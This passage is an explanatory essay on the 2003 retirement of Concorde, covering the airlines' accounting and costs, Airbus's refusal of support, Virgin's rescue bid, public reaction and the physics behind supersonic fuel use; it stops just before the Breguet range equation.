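British Airways said that retiring Concorde would cost it £84 million in write-offs. Most of this was an accounting charge rather than a payment. When an airline buys something it expects to use for years, such as an aircraft, a new cabin or a stock of spares, it records the item as an asset and charges part of the cost against its profits each year. If it retires the aircraft early, it has to charge whatever is left all at once. British Airways did not publish a breakdown, but the £84 million probably included some of its recent spending on Concorde, such as the £14 million cabin refit.

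British Airways put the charge for retiring Concorde into its accounts for the year to 31 March 2003, which had ended ten days before the announcement. Done thought this could stop the airline from returning to profit, but it still reported an operating profit of £295 million after the charge and a pre-tax profit of £135 million. Air France set aside €59 million in the same way. The two charges add up to about $200 million, the figure Fortune gave for retiring both fleets.

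A write-off of this kind is a poor reason to keep or retire an aircraft, because the money has already been spent. If British Airways had flown Concorde until 2009, it would have charged most of the same £84 million to its profits over those six years.

British taxpayers had spent over a billion pounds developing Concorde by the 1980s. Economists call this a sunk cost because nothing the airlines did in 2003 could recover it, so it should not have affected their decision. When Sir Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic wanted to take over the aircraft, Lord Marshall replied that British Airways had paid over £155 million for its fleet and had since invested more than £1 billion in the operation. Those sums were relevant to what a buyer should pay, but not to whether the next year's flights would make money.

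Whether flying Concorde still paid depended on the costs British Airways could avoid by stopping: fuel, crew, landing fees, compulsory upgrades and maintenance, which recurred every year and which Airbus forecast would cost more. The airline had spent millions on making five of its Concordes safe to fly again, and by 2003 it could not recover that money. It had shelved the same work on the other two by March, according to Flight International. It could still avoid that expense, and with one daily flight it had little use for seven aircraft.

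British Airways was trying to cut £1.1 billion from its annual costs by March 2005 and, as Done reported, had decided that it could not keep any loss-making operations. It was also aiming for a 10 per cent operating margin, according to Aviation Strategy, so even a Concorde that broke even would have made that target harder to reach. Tim Coombs, a consultant at Aviation Economics, told AFP that Concorde was still "a great thing to have in terms of publicity", and a richer airline might have accepted a loss for the sake of prestige.

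### Was the Iraq war to blame?

The war in Iraq began on 20 March 2003, three weeks before the announcements. Eddington accepted that the threat of war and then the fighting had further reduced demand for premium travel, but denied that the retirement was a direct result. He said the airline had acted on "a long-term revenue and cost trend rather than recent events".

Most of the evidence supports him. Air France's passenger numbers had fallen by two-fifths well before the war, and Spinetta said that the service had lost money ever since it restarted, which includes the months when it was half full. British Airways never brought back its second daily flight. In February Air France was already complaining that companies were limiting their travel budgets, according to Breaking Travel News' *Air France February 2003 Traffic* (2003). The report that British Airways had shelved its last two modifications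 appeared in an issue dated 18 to 24 March, so the airline must have decided this before the fighting started or in its first days. Concorde had also survived the Gulf War of 1991, when the airlines could expect demand to return. In the Los Angeles Times' *Economic Woes Bring End to Flights of Supersonic Jets*, Gert Zonneveld, an analyst at the bank WestLB Panmure, said that Concorde had "never really recovered" from the crash and the terrorist attacks.

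The war and the months leading up to it made things much worse. If Air France's flights had been half full until 20 March and a fifth full after that, the average for March would have been about 38 per cent. The ministry's figure was below 30 per cent, so passengers must have been staying away before the fighting began, presumably because they expected it. British Airways also reported that the threat and outbreak of war had hit its revenue and forward bookings across the company (Breaking Travel News, *British Airways Traffic and Capacity*, 2003).

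In the English version of its announcement, published by Breaking Travel News as *Air France Comment on Concorde*, Air France gave long-term, structural reasons for not flying Concorde after 31 October, the end of its summer timetable. It gave the current economic situation as its reason for suspending flights earlier, on 31 May. On that account, the slump of early 2003 brought the end of Air France's Concorde flights forward by five months.

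## Who decided to end the service, and could someone else have continued it?

British Airways and Air France each presented the retirement as a commercial decision, which is believable because both had lost passengers. But three weeks later the chairman of British Airways said that Air France and Airbus had forced his airline to stop. Jock Lowe, who had managed Concorde at British Airways in the late 1990s, thought the 1962 treaty obliged both countries to keep supporting the aircraft. Jean-Louis Chatelain, the Air France captain, said twenty years later that governments had made the decision.

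Whether another operator could have taken over depends on which of these accounts is right. If the airlines had simply lost interest in Concorde, another airline could have bought the aircraft, but if Airbus or the authorities had ended the service, a buyer could not legally have flown them.

### Did Airbus and Air France force British Airways to stop?

The airlines and Airbus clearly worked together before the announcements of 10 April 2003. Air France said it had made its decision in close contact with Airbus. British Airways did not mention Air France in its notice, according to *Concorde Retirement 2003* by Heritage Concorde, a group that helps conserve the aircraft. But British Airways launched special Concorde fares the same day, and Flight International concluded that the two airlines had had time to plan simultaneous announcements.

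On 1 May Lord Marshall, the chairman of British Airways, gave Webster a different account. He said that Airbus had refused to support Concorde beyond the end of October because it wanted to move the staff to more profitable production lines. He also said that British Airways would have been keen to continue if the French had shared the extra maintenance costs, and that Airbus would have found it much harder to refuse if the two airlines had taken the same position.

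Marshall had an interest in blaming Airbus. Sir Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic was publicly asking for the aircraft, and Marshall's explanation gave British Airways an answer both to people who wanted it to keep flying Concorde and to people who wanted it to let Virgin try. His account also fits poorly with the airline's own announcement that falling revenue could not justify the investment. British Airways had already shelved the modifications to its last two Concordes by March. Even in the interview, Marshall said only that the airline "might well have considered continuing".

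Airbus did refuse, though. Its chief executive, Noël Forgeard, told the Financial Times that Airbus would "absolutely not" support another operator, in remarks that Flight International reprinted. He said that the aircraft was not unsafe, but that Airbus would have to charge "such an incredible amount" for support that the idea was unrealistic.

Airbus was apparently still considering continued service when it met the airlines earlier in the year, because it forecast their maintenance costs for several years ahead. Perhaps the forecast persuaded Air France to leave, since it was losing the most passengers, and British Airways then faced the support costs alone. Airbus would have had only one customer, flying five half-empty aircraft, and little reason to keep a specialist team. Without the minutes of the meeting this order of events is a guess, but it fits both the airlines' announcements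 and Marshall's complaint. If it is right, Airbus and Air France made it much harder for British Airways to continue, but British Airways was also close to giving up.

Airbus had other reasons to want to stop. Chatelain said its priority at the time was developing the A380, a very large airliner. The French criminal inquiry into the crash was also still open, which probably made the company less willing to remain responsible for a 1960s design.

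### Why one company could ground the aircraft

British Airways owned its Concordes, but it could not keep flying them without Airbus, which held the type certificate. Airlines report cracks, leaks and failures to the certificate holder, whose engineers work out the cause, design a repair or modification, and get the regulator to approve it. The holder then tells every operator what to do and makes sure that approved parts are available. The linings added to Concorde's fuel tanks after the crash were developed this way.

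If nobody does this engineering work, faults go uncorrected, the regulator has no good basis for treating each aircraft as safe, and the certificates of airworthiness cannot continue. The service would therefore end if Airbus's engineers stopped work, even if Airbus did not forbid anyone to fly Concorde.

Another company can in principle take over as type certificate holder if it has the drawings, the test data and enough qualified engineers, and if the regulator accepts it. Heritage Concorde reports that Airbus was unwilling to pass the role on. Heritage Concorde calls the document the airworthiness certificate, but the duties it describes, such as monitoring safety modifications and advising the airline's engineers, are those of the type certificate holder.

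According to Hansard, British Airways had been responsible since 1984 for Britain's share of this support, for Air France's Concordes as well as its own. But the airline still depended on the manufacturers being willing to do the work.

### Could Britain have used the 1962 treaty?

Lowe told Webster that British Airways should have invoked the treaty, which he thought obliged Britain and France to keep supporting Concorde even if one of them wanted to withdraw. He was a well-informed critic who also backed Virgin's bid and believed that Concorde could make money for several more years.

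The treaty's text, which Owen reprints, gives Lowe's argument little help. The most helpful phrase is in the first article, where production includes spares. But that article is about how to divide the work and cost of making spares, and doesn't specify how long anyone must keep making them. The treaty has no terms on airline service or on how long support should last.

In March 1974 Michael McNair-Wilson, an MP, asked which provisions of the treaty covered one partner continuing the project alone. Michael Meacher, a minister, replied that there were none, because the treaty referred only to the decision to develop and produce the aircraft jointly (Hansard, 1974). In Heritage Concorde's reading, nothing in the treaty would have stopped one country from continuing alone at its own expense. This is closer to the treaty's text than Lowe's version, but the freedom to continue would have been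 of little use without Airbus.

British Airways could not have invoked the treaty anyway, because the parties were the two governments. The British government would have had to bring a claim against France, and that claim would have been weak. M. J. Michell, the official who had worked on Concorde, learned years later that French government lawyers had expected to lose if they sued Britain for pulling out of the project in the 1960s. That case would have been about development, the treaty's main subject, whereas a British case in 2003 would have rested on the word "spares". The two governments had also passed the support costs to their airlines in the 1980s. By then one of the joint committees that ran the project had stopped functioning, and another was holding what Michell believed was its last meeting.

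The treaty may still have been formally in force, since the official record, UK Parliament's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, gives the date it took effect but no end date. British ministers could perhaps have used the treaty to embarrass the French government, but they showed no sign of wanting to.

### Did the governments decide?

Chatelain told Thomas that the transport ministries of both countries had made the decision and left the airworthiness authorities to carry it out. According to him, the authorities said they would not continue the certification, which "killed operations" for both airlines. He flew Concorde until the end and had served on the accident investigation, so he may have heard things that never became public. But he was speaking twenty years later, and he did not name an official or a document.

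After the crash, officials worked to return Concorde to service. An Anglo-French working group of senior government officials and aviation authorities began coordinating that work on 17 August 2000, the day after the suspension (Hansard, 2001). The effort succeeded.

British ministers' statements in 2003 contradict Chatelain. In January the transport minister David Jamieson told an MP in a written answer that Concorde's service life was "a commercial decision" and that the operator could extend it by making suitable modifications (Hansard, 2003). In early May the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said on the radio that she would be very interested to look at a proposal from Branson and would discuss it with the transport secretary, according to TravelMole's *Branson bid wins Government support* (2003). It would be odd for her to invite a rescue plan if her own government had just ended the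 service. In July her colleague Jacqui Smith said in another written answer that airlines would determine the demand for supersonic travel (Hansard, 2003).

The French government's role is less clear. The state was still Air France's majority shareholder in 2003, so ministers could have told the airline privately what they wanted. Chatelain may also have been describing a consequence of Airbus's refusal. Once Airbus had said it would stop supporting the aircraft, the authorities would have had to tell the airlines that the certificates could not continue. A pilot could easily have taken this for an official decision to ground Concorde.

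The British Parliament had little part in the decision. On the day of the announcement Richard Younger-Ross, a Liberal Democrat MP, proposed an early day motion, a statement that MPs can sign but that the House of Commons rarely debates. In it he accepted the two airlines' decision "with regret" and congratulated the people who had built and flown Concorde, and 30 MPs signed it. Ministers regarded the retirement as the airlines' business, so they gave MPs no proposal to vote on, and they did not mention a public inquiry in any of their answers. British taxpayers had spent over a billion pounds on Concorde, but ministers did not think any elected body had to consent to its withdrawal.

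Hewitt took the same position on what should happen to the aircraft. When an MP asked what role she had in choosing their destinations, she replied on 10 November 2003 that public ownership had ended in 1984 and that the decision belonged to British Airways, "the legal owner", according to Hansard. One of the Concordes left Heathrow for a museum in New York the same day.

### Virgin's bid

Branson made his first offer on the day of the announcement, saying that Virgin had been "flooded with calls" from the public and from British Airways staff. He told Flight International that if Virgin examined the figures and thought it could make a success of Concorde, it would ask British Airways for the aircraft at the price the airline had paid, which he gave as £1. He also wanted the airport slots and other facilities that went with them. The offer gave Virgin excellent publicity without committing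 it to anything before it had seen the accounts.

Branson's claim that British Airways had paid £1 for each Concorde was only partly accurate, because the airline had received just two of its seven for a token price. He had a stronger case when he said that taxpayers had paid for Concorde and that British Airways was merely its "custodian". But the government had settled its financial claims on the fleet in 1984 and did not try to reopen the deal.

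Virgin also claimed that the government's sale agreement in the 1980s would let another British company operate the fleet if it ever wanted to (Harrison, 2003, *Branson unveils £1 rescue bid for unwanted Concorde*). If the clause existed, it might have obliged British Airways to hand over the aircraft, but it could not have obliged Airbus to support them.

British Airways refused throughout. It did not give Branson the Concorde financial results he asked for, and he called its attitude "totally baffling", according to TravelMole's *BA chairman says Concorde stays grounded* (2003). The airline said its review with Airbus had shown no realistic prospect of flying Concorde after 2003, "whether by us or any other operator". Branson and Marshall then argued live on the television chat show *Richard and Judy*. Marshall said the manufacturers had effectively made the decision. When Branson asked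 whether British Airways had pressed Airbus to refuse, Marshall denied it. British Airways had an obvious interest in keeping its best-known aircraft away from a rival, but Airbus had enough reasons of its own to refuse.

In June Virgin raised its offer to £1 million for each of the five working Concordes, including spares, and asked for the two grounded ones free. It also proposed a trust with British Airways, Air France, Airbus, BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce to keep Concorde flying, and pledged £1 million towards it, according to Travel News Asia's *Branson outlines alternative plans to keep Concorde flying* (2003). British Airways replied that the aircraft were "not for sale", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Virgin Bid to Acquire Concorde Won't Fly*.

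The bid almost certainly could not have worked without Airbus. Virgin could have found the money to buy the aircraft, and Lowe said that recently retired engineers would be very willing to help. According to TravelMole's *BA accused of industrial vandalism over Concorde plans* (2003), Virgin planned to take spares from the two grounded Concordes, which would have eased the shortage of parts for a while. But Airbus had the design records and the regulator's approval to change the design, and retired engineers and second-hand parts could not replace those. Even the proposed trust needed Airbus as a member.

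If Airbus had agreed to continue supporting Concorde at a price, the purchase would have been a small part of Virgin's costs. On the lowest reading of Airbus's forecast, the extra maintenance alone would have cost £8 million a year, more than the £5 million Virgin was offering for the whole fleet. Virgin said it had lower costs than British Airways, but this advantage would have made little difference to the price of support, spares and compulsory upgrades.

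Virgin's plans were optimistic. It wanted to fly to New York, Barbados and Dubai, but much of the direct route to Dubai lies over land, where Concorde could not fly supersonically. Branson talked of running the fleet for 20 or 30 years, while British Airways had reckoned before the crash that the airframes would be viable until 2006 and potentially 2012. With Airbus's help, Virgin might have kept Concorde going for a few years, perhaps accepting a loss for the publicity, but nobody outside British Airways saw the accounts that would have settled whether it could.

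### From a decision to a loss

In April 2003 the airlines could still have changed their minds. They had nine working Concordes between them, with trained crews, maintenance staff and a support team at Airbus. Over the next eight months they and Airbus gave up nearly all of this.

Air France stopped first, carrying its last passengers on 31 May. Within four weeks it had flown its four working Concordes to museums or display sites near Washington, at Le Bourget, at Toulouse and in south-west Germany. Two of them had gone by the time Virgin raised its offer on 22 June. Workers took the wings and tail fin off the one sent to Germany to move it by barge and road. A fifth aircraft was in pieces for a major overhaul when the airline announced the retirement, and staff reassembled only its outer shell, for display.

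British Airways ended its passenger flights on 24 October 2003. Its five working aircraft then flew to Manchester, Seattle, New York, Barbados and Bristol. The flight to Bristol, on 26 November, was the last by any Concorde. The two aircraft that the airline had never modified after the crash did not fly again. One went to a Scottish museum by road and sea, and the other stayed at Heathrow.

A museum aircraft can look intact but be far from able to fly. Staff normally drain the fuel and hydraulic fluid before letting visitors near it, and seals dry out when nobody runs the systems. Both airlines also auctioned Concorde parts to the public in late 2003, which scattered items that a later operator might have needed.

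The skills were lost in a similar way. Under European rules, a pilot's permission to fly a particular type of airliner lasts a year, and renewing it requires a check in the aircraft or a simulator. Once the flights stopped, the Concorde crews retrained on other aircraft or retired. Airbus may have moved its specialists to other work, as Marshall said it intended to. The manuals survived, but fewer and fewer people had used them.

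No single step made the withdrawal irreversible, but each made restarting the service more expensive. By the end of 2003, a new operator would have had to buy back a museum aircraft, train new crews and pay engineers to relearn the design, all at once. This is a strong form of hysteresis. If business travellers had returned in 2004, their fares would have removed one cause of the retirement without bringing back the certificate holder, the crews or the fleet.

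### Attempts to fly one again

Later campaigners only wanted to fly one Concorde at air shows and on national occasions, as some other historic aircraft do. They would not have had to fill passenger seats, but the aircraft would still have needed someone to take responsibility for its design.

The idea of keeping one Concorde flying for heritage purposes was already in trouble before the last passenger flight. *Concorde Continues to Attract Headlines*, in Business Travel News Europe, cited a report in The Times that Airbus would not support even a single Concorde on the air show circuit after the withdrawal. According to Virgin, British Airways still said on 24 October that it would look at the idea, then dropped it within days. In a statement carried by Travel News Asia, Virgin called this "a smokescreen" and complained that the airline had not matched its offer of £1 million for a heritage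 trust. Virgin was not a neutral source, but British Airways can't have had much hope of running a heritage flight if Airbus had already refused to help.

Former flight crew, engineers and enthusiasts then formed the Save Concorde Group. By December 2004, 20,000 people had signed its petition, and 26 MPs signed a motion supporting it, according to UK Parliament (2004). The motion asked the government to talk to Airbus, Rolls-Royce, British Airways and the Civil Aviation Authority about getting one Concorde flying by 21 January 2007, the 31st anniversary of its first passenger services, but no Concorde had returned to flight by then.

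Some MPs kept trying to get a Concorde flying again. In 2006 a group of them proposed that the government recommission one to carry the royal family, according to UK Defence Journal's *The failed bid to use Concorde as Britain's Air Force One*. John Randall, whose constituency was near Heathrow, introduced a bill to protect historic vehicles, hoping to keep one Concorde airworthy for ceremonial flights. He suggested the opening of the 2012 London Olympics as a target, according to FLYER's *Concorde in Commons debate*, but admitted that there were large obstacles, and Concorde did not fly at the Olympics.

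Campaigners had more success with work on the ground than with returning Concorde to flight. In 2010 the museum at Le Bourget and volunteer technicians from Air France planned to restore one aircraft so that it could taxi under its own power. British and French enthusiasts also began inspecting its engines, hoping eventually for demonstration flights, but no Concorde has flown since 2003.

The government did not change its position. During the 2010–2015 parliament, the official petitions website rejected a request to bring Concorde back, on the ground that neither the government nor Parliament was directly responsible for it, according to UK Parliament's *Bring Back Concord*. The site accepted a similar petition in the next parliament. According to UK Parliament's *Call on the government to encourage Concorde to return to the skies*, that petition closed with 45 of the 10,000 signatures it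 needed for a government reply, though it may have had no organised campaign behind it.

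## How did passengers and the public respond to the loss?

After the retirement, each crossing took regular passengers about three and a half hours longer. Most other people had never flown on Concorde and lost only an aircraft they liked to watch. Some who lived under its flight path were glad to see it go. Only ministers and airline managers had any power over the decision, so their response also helps show whether anyone accepted the loss.

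### Where the regular passengers went

Many of the bankers, lawyers and executives who had kept Concorde in business left before the airlines announced its end. Bannister, the chief Concorde pilot, told Kamp (2003) that some of them had started "writing Concorde out of their travel policies". According to Quest (2003), in *Why Concorde mattered*, the fare was around double British Airways' business-class fare, and finance directors would no longer approve it. Smith wrote in *Concorde and the mothballing of ambition* (April 2003) that most regular customers had moved to first class while Concorde was grounded, but he gave no source.

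Slower planes had also become more comfortable. Around 2000, British Airways introduced business-class seats that fold flat into beds. The beds are most useful on the overnight flight from New York, because passengers who sleep through it lose few waking hours. They help less on a daytime flight to New York. Concorde had left London at 10:30 in the morning and landed there at about 9:30 local time.

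People who still flew Concorde in 2003 felt its loss. Marc Jacobs, a fashion designer who flew between Paris and New York up to three times a month, told Kamp that he used to arrive by eight in the morning ready to work, but on an ordinary flight he got in at noon and "felt funky". The broadcaster Sir David Frost, who made about 20 return trips a year, told Eddington that he could present live television in both London and New York only by flying Concorde, according to Creedy. On slower aircraft, Frost's trips would have taken about 140 more hours a year.

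Kevin Roberts, who ran the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, said in Robb Report's *Goodbye Concorde, Hello Bizjet* (2003) that Concorde gave him an extra day a week. He took 20 or 30 flights a year, which saved him only one or two hours a week in the air. The rest of his extra day presumably came from arriving fit to work. He planned to go back to first class, which he thought was excellent. Andrew Taee, a former investment banker who had made the trip hundreds of times, said that without Concorde "you'd have to do a lot less", so some travel probably stopped.

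Private jets were an alternative for the very rich. Robb Report put the cost of chartering one that could fly non-stop both ways at $160,000 to $200,000 for the round trip. A Concorde return cost about $12,000, so at least 14 people would have had to share the jet to match that fare. No private jet was supersonic, but they saved time on the ground because passengers could be in the air within minutes of reaching the airport. Most of the people who praised private jets in the article worked for firms that sold or chartered them.

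Other airlines tried flying aircraft with only premium seats. In 2005 Eos, founded by a former British Airways director, began flying from Stansted to New York with just 48 passengers on each aircraft, according to London Air Travel's *BA100* (2019). A rival, MAXjet, started a similar service, but both had failed by mid-2008.

British Airways started its own all-business-class flights to New York in September 2009 from London City, the airport nearest the banks. They had 32 seats and used Concorde's old flight numbers, BA001 and BA002. The service soon grew to two flights a day but went back to one in 2016, and the airline stopped taking bookings in March 2020 because of the pandemic and then ended the route, according to Business Traveller's *British Airways confirms end of all business class LCY-JFK service* (2020). A refuelling stop at Shannon in Ireland made the flights to New York slower,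 but passengers went through American immigration there. That saved some time on arrival, though far less than Concorde had saved in the air. The route began six years after Concorde stopped, so it can't explain where passengers went in 2003.

Telephone and video meetings may have replaced some trips. In the week of the announcement, one reader told BBC News' *Is it right to ground Concorde?* (2003) that video-conferencing had reduced the need for fast business travel. People who doubt that new supersonic airliners would find customers now make the same argument about Zoom. But there seems to be no evidence of how many former Concorde passengers held meetings this way.

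Neither airline appears to have published figures showing where its Concorde customers went, and there were too few of them to show up in general traffic data. British Airways was carrying about 36,000 Concorde passengers a year, just under 50 per flight, while Heathrow handled 60 million passengers. Madsen Pirie, who flew on Concorde five times, writes in the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* that it drew its passengers from first and business class. Most of them probably went back there, as Roberts intended to. Once British Airways and Air France no longer offered supersonic speed, any airline with a good bed could compete for these customers.

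### The farewell season

Demand jumped as soon as Concorde's retirement was announced. British Airways put special fares on sale the same day, according to FLYER (2003), and sold all 1,000 of its discount tickets in a day. Eddington told Creedy that some offers combined Concorde in one direction with an ordinary flight in the other. If each of the 1,000 tickets covered one Concorde flight, they would have filled the airline's empty seats for about ten days.

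By 1 May Air France's Concordes were at least 70 per cent full, according to Webster, up from about a fifth before the announcement. Duval, who flew them, gives slightly lower numbers. His last return trip to New York, on 5 May, carried 69 passengers out and 65 back, although more than 400 people were waiting for tickets. On 30 May, the day before Air France's last scheduled flight, there were only 57 on board, and he wrote years later that he still did not know why. The waiting list may have included many people who wanted a cheap fare or a particular date.

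British Airways did better. Kamp found its flights at or near capacity that summer and watched one passenger propose to his girlfriend as the aircraft reached Mach 2. In The Moscow Times' *A Final Flight of Fancy on Concorde*, a property manager said he had no regrets about spending $11,000 on a return ticket to fulfil a dream. A lawyer on about his 26th Concorde flight said it used to feel like a private jet, but now everyone was partying and taking photographs.

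Jock Lowe, the former Concorde manager, told Webster that the rush for tickets proved how popular Concorde still was. In 2013 he also insisted that it had been making money in its final months, according to BBC News' *Could Concorde ever fly again?*. He may be right on both points, but a farewell season is a poor guide to normal demand. British Airways was selling a last chance to fly on Concorde, partly at a discount, and people who fly once to fulfil a dream don't become regular customers. Frost's 20 return trips a year filled 40 seats, so replacing him with people who wanted a single one-way flight would have required 40 new customers every year.

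The last scheduled flight landed at Heathrow on 24 October 2003, just after two other Concordes carrying guests and competition winners. According to Milmo (2003), in *Crowds awestruck as Concorde touches down for last time*, about 5,000 people came to watch, and the phrase he heard most often was "Isn't it sad?" Sheila Fogarty, a cleaner at an airport hotel, complained that the aircraft had often deafened her, but she had come in early to see it and was in tears. More than five million people in Britain watched on television, according to Creedy. That is roughly one person in twelve and about twice the number of journeys British Airways had sold on Concorde in 27 years.

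### What the public thought, and what it did

No pollster seems to have asked the British or French public whether Concorde should stop flying. The closest evidence is a BBC poll on what people wanted to do before they died, which ranked flying on Concorde in the top five, according to Quest. That shows the wish was popular, but people who wanted to fly on Concorde could still have thought the airlines were right to retire it.

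The comments that BBC News printed in April 2003 give a better idea of the range of opinion. The readers chose to write in, so they are not a fair sample of the public, though the editors said the selection reflected the balance of comments received. Most were sad or proud. Many called Concorde beautiful, and several said they had hoped to fly on it if they ever had the money. Others thought the airlines were right to retire it because it was old, unsafe or losing money. A man in London could not understand "what all the fuss is about", and a woman in Reading said she would be very glad to lose the daily roar overhead. One reader in Scotland welcomed the retirement as a case of people rejecting a technical advance that was of little use to them.

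Some people in Gonesse, where the Air France Concorde had crashed, wanted the flights to end sooner. Eight days before the retirement announcement, the town's mayor, Jean-Pierre Blazy, told the French parliament that residents had been traumatised by the crash and were worried by a series of recent technical faults. He asked whether Air France might bring forward the aircraft's retirement, according to the Assemblée nationale. The transport minister replied that close monitoring made it safe to continue, and that the airline should judge the commercial case.

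Attachment to Concorde led to some organised campaigning, but it came late. The campaigners' petition page, *Bring Back Concorde!*, dates the Save Concorde Group's founding to 26 November 2003, the day of the last flight. The group planned to deliver its petition to the prime minister's residence the following October, according to AVweb's *Concorde Group Presses On*. The campaigners think social media could probably have prevented the retirement if it had existed then.

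Later online petitions to return Concorde to flight drew few signatures. UK Parliament's *Repatriate Concorde*, which asked the state to take over one Concorde and keep it flying, collected 363 in six months. UK Parliament's *Get Concorde back to flight*, which asked only for talks with British Airways, collected 231. Both fell far short of the 10,000 needed for a government reply. The aircraft had been in museums for years by then, so these totals probably understate how many people would have signed in 2003, but they show that an easy way to sign was not enough to revive the cause.

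Concorde's opponents in the 1970s had organised much more effectively than its admirers did in 2003. Kamp describes American groups such as the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which won the support of members of Congress. In March 1976 the authority that ran New York's airports banned the aircraft from Kennedy Airport, and the airlines needed a year and a half and several court cases to overturn the ban. Local residents had an airport authority they could lobby and a strong reason to do it, because the noise was over their own houses, whereas Concorde's admirers in 2003 had neither.

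### How governments and airlines took it

British MPs were more enthusiastic about Concorde's return than about saving it. In July 2001, when a modified Concorde made its first test flight, 138 MPs signed a motion of congratulations that looked forward to normal services, according to UK Parliament, although two later withdrew. The 2003 motion about its retirement drew 30 signatures, only 13 of them from MPs who had signed the earlier one. Signing a motion takes an MP almost no effort, and many MPs ignore motions, so the counts are at best a rough guide to opinion, but the retirement clearly did not become a popular cause in Parliament.

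In June 2003 the French deputy Jacques Myard wrote that the French felt they owned Concorde in a way, since they had helped to pay for it, and asked whether the government had examined every possibility of keeping it in service. He also objected to giving a foreign museum an aircraft that was part of France's heritage. According to the Assemblée nationale, the ministry replied that Air France chose its own fleet. The reply came out on 18 August, more than seven weeks after the last French Concorde had left for a museum.

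French leaders joined in the farewell. The transport minister was on board the Concorde that Air France delivered to a museum near Washington, according to Duval, and President Jacques Chirac wanted to see one fly at the Paris air show. Duval had practised a display flight in the simulator, but the airline settled for an ordinary approach and landing.

The airlines treated the retirement as both a loss and an occasion for celebration. Flight International reported that Eddington promised to make Concorde's final six months "a time for celebration". Lord Marshall, the chairman of British Airways, defended the decision but told Kamp that Concorde's end was "a huge backward step for technology" and that most adults alive at the time would probably not see another supersonic airliner.

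### Did aviation go backwards?

Marshall's critics agreed with him that the retirement was a backward step. Quest wrote that "technology has gone into reverse", and called it the first time that aviation had failed to build on an advance. Frost thought the retirement "almost Luddite". Smith, who worked for a travel company, thought Concorde was past its sell-by date and saw no need to mourn it. But it depressed him that nobody had built anything to match a 1960s design, which he took as a sign that people had given up on improving air travel.

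Blake Scholl, whose company Boom Supersonic is developing a supersonic airliner, made the same complaint more than twenty years later. He told Calder, in *Affordable London to New York flights in under four hours*, that aviation had sped up from the Wright brothers to Concorde and then "went backwards", which to his knowledge had happened only in aerospace. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right about speed, since airline passengers in 2026 could not cross the Atlantic as fast as they could in 1976.

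Flying improved on other measures. Gérard Blanc, a senior Airbus executive, told Kamp that the priorities were now "cost, environment, and comfort", and that time would matter less when passengers could rest, work and shower on board. Eddington told Creedy in 2018 that manufacturers had kept to about 80 or 85 per cent of the speed of sound and concentrated on efficiency, which cut emissions and helped to make fares much cheaper in real terms, so many more people could fly. Chatelain, the Air France captain, has taken a similar view.

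Concorde's fuel use supports its critics. Kamp reports that it burned about twice as much fuel on an Atlantic crossing as a 400-seat jumbo jet. It had a quarter of the seats, so it used about eight times as much fuel per seat. Passengers also disagreed about how much speed was worth. General Chuck Yeager, the first pilot to break the sound barrier, found Concorde cramped and preferred a jumbo jet.

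But the airlines could offer both Concorde and cheap flights, as they had for 27 years. Stopping one daily Concorde flight made no noticeable difference to fares or emissions. Blanc and Eddington's argument therefore better explains why manufacturers invested in efficient aircraft than why the last few Concordes had to stop flying. The airlines' accounts and Airbus's refusal are enough to explain the retirement.

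The complaint about ambition has a similar weakness, because a society can stop paying for something like Concorde without losing its ambition. The aircraft carried a few people at great speed for a fare most could not pay, and some historians regard it as a costly act of political vanity, according to History of Government. The critics have a stronger point when they say that nobody publicly weighed the loss of the capability, since the airlines and Airbus were only deciding whether to keep a small, unprofitable fleet in service.

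### In what sense did people accept it?

Most of Concorde's users accepted its loss, if acceptance means switching without protest. The corporate customers who left between 2001 and 2003 chose slower flights while Concorde tickets were still on sale, which is strong evidence that they thought the time saved was no longer worth the fare. Frost and Jacobs, who had no such choice, complained to journalists and then took the ordinary flight, which shows only that they could manage without Concorde.

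People's behaviour as customers can also differ from their opinions as citizens. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, opposed building an American supersonic airliner because the poor would be paying for jet-setters' flights. He later flew on Concorde regularly, and told Kamp it was very efficient but "goddamned expensive".

The wider public mourned Concorde but tolerated its loss. People watched the last landing and bought souvenirs, but there was no large campaign in the six months when one might have changed something. Indifference explains only part of this. Some people did not care and others were pleased, but five million watched on television. Most of those who did care had enjoyed Concorde from the ground or as an idea, and losing it did not make their own journeys slower or their work harder. Most people will not fight hard over a loss like that, even if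 it saddens them.

Habit probably mattered more for passengers than for the public. During fifteen months without Concorde, companies had learned that they could do business at subsonic speed. The public had not forgotten the aircraft, judging by the welcome it received in 2001 and the crowds in 2003.

Admirers of Concorde had no vote or right of appeal in what ministers called a commercial decision. This also kept protest down, though it is hard to say by how much. Virgin's account of the calls it received about Sir Richard Branson's offer suggests that some people acted when they saw an opening. But nothing stopped people from marching or starting a petition that summer, and the Save Concorde Group formed only after the last landing. A formal way to object would probably have led to more protest, and perhaps a better public explanation from Airbus, but it is doubtful that anyone would have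 come forward to pay for the flights.

No public body was asked to consent to the withdrawal, and none did. The closest thing to formal consent was the MPs' motion of April 2003, which the House of Commons never voted on.

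## Why did no successor appear for two decades?

Concorde's retirement in 2003 ended supersonic travel because no manufacturer had a replacement ready, and none put one into service in the next twenty years. People usually blame the physics of supersonic flight, the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, or a lack of customers. These obstacles add to each other, and the physics comes first because no government or manufacturer could change it.

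### Why supersonic flight takes so much fuel

Below the speed of sound, the air ahead of an aircraft starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Above Mach 1 it has no time to move, and its pressure and temperature jump across a thin shock wave. The engines have to supply the energy that creates shock waves, and engineers call the extra resistance wave drag. As Starr explains in *The Supersonic Conundrum*, a shock wave is a little like the bow wave of a fast motor boat, and it lasts as long as the aircraft stays supersonic.

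Wave drag lowers an aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio (L/D), the weight that each tonne of thrust can hold up in level flight. The French Air and Space Academy's study *De Concorde aux nouveaux projets d'avions supersoniques* (2019) gives Concorde's ratio at Mach 2 as 7.14. Virginia Tech's lecture notes *Supersonic Aerodynamics* (2016) give 18 to 20 for ordinary airliners. Concorde therefore needed more than two and a half times as much thrust per tonne of aircraft as an ordinary airliner.

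Its engines also burned more fuel for the same thrust. A modern airliner engine saves fuel by using a large fan to push a lot of air backwards fairly slowly. At supersonic speed a fan that wide would cause too much drag, so the engine has to be narrow and push less air much faster. Concorde's engines burned about 1.2 kilograms of fuel an hour for each kilogram of thrust, and the newest subsonic engines burn roughly half that, according to the AAE's figures.

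Engineers combine these quantities in the Breguet range equation, which gives the share of an aircraft's weight that it burns as fuel while cruising a given distance:

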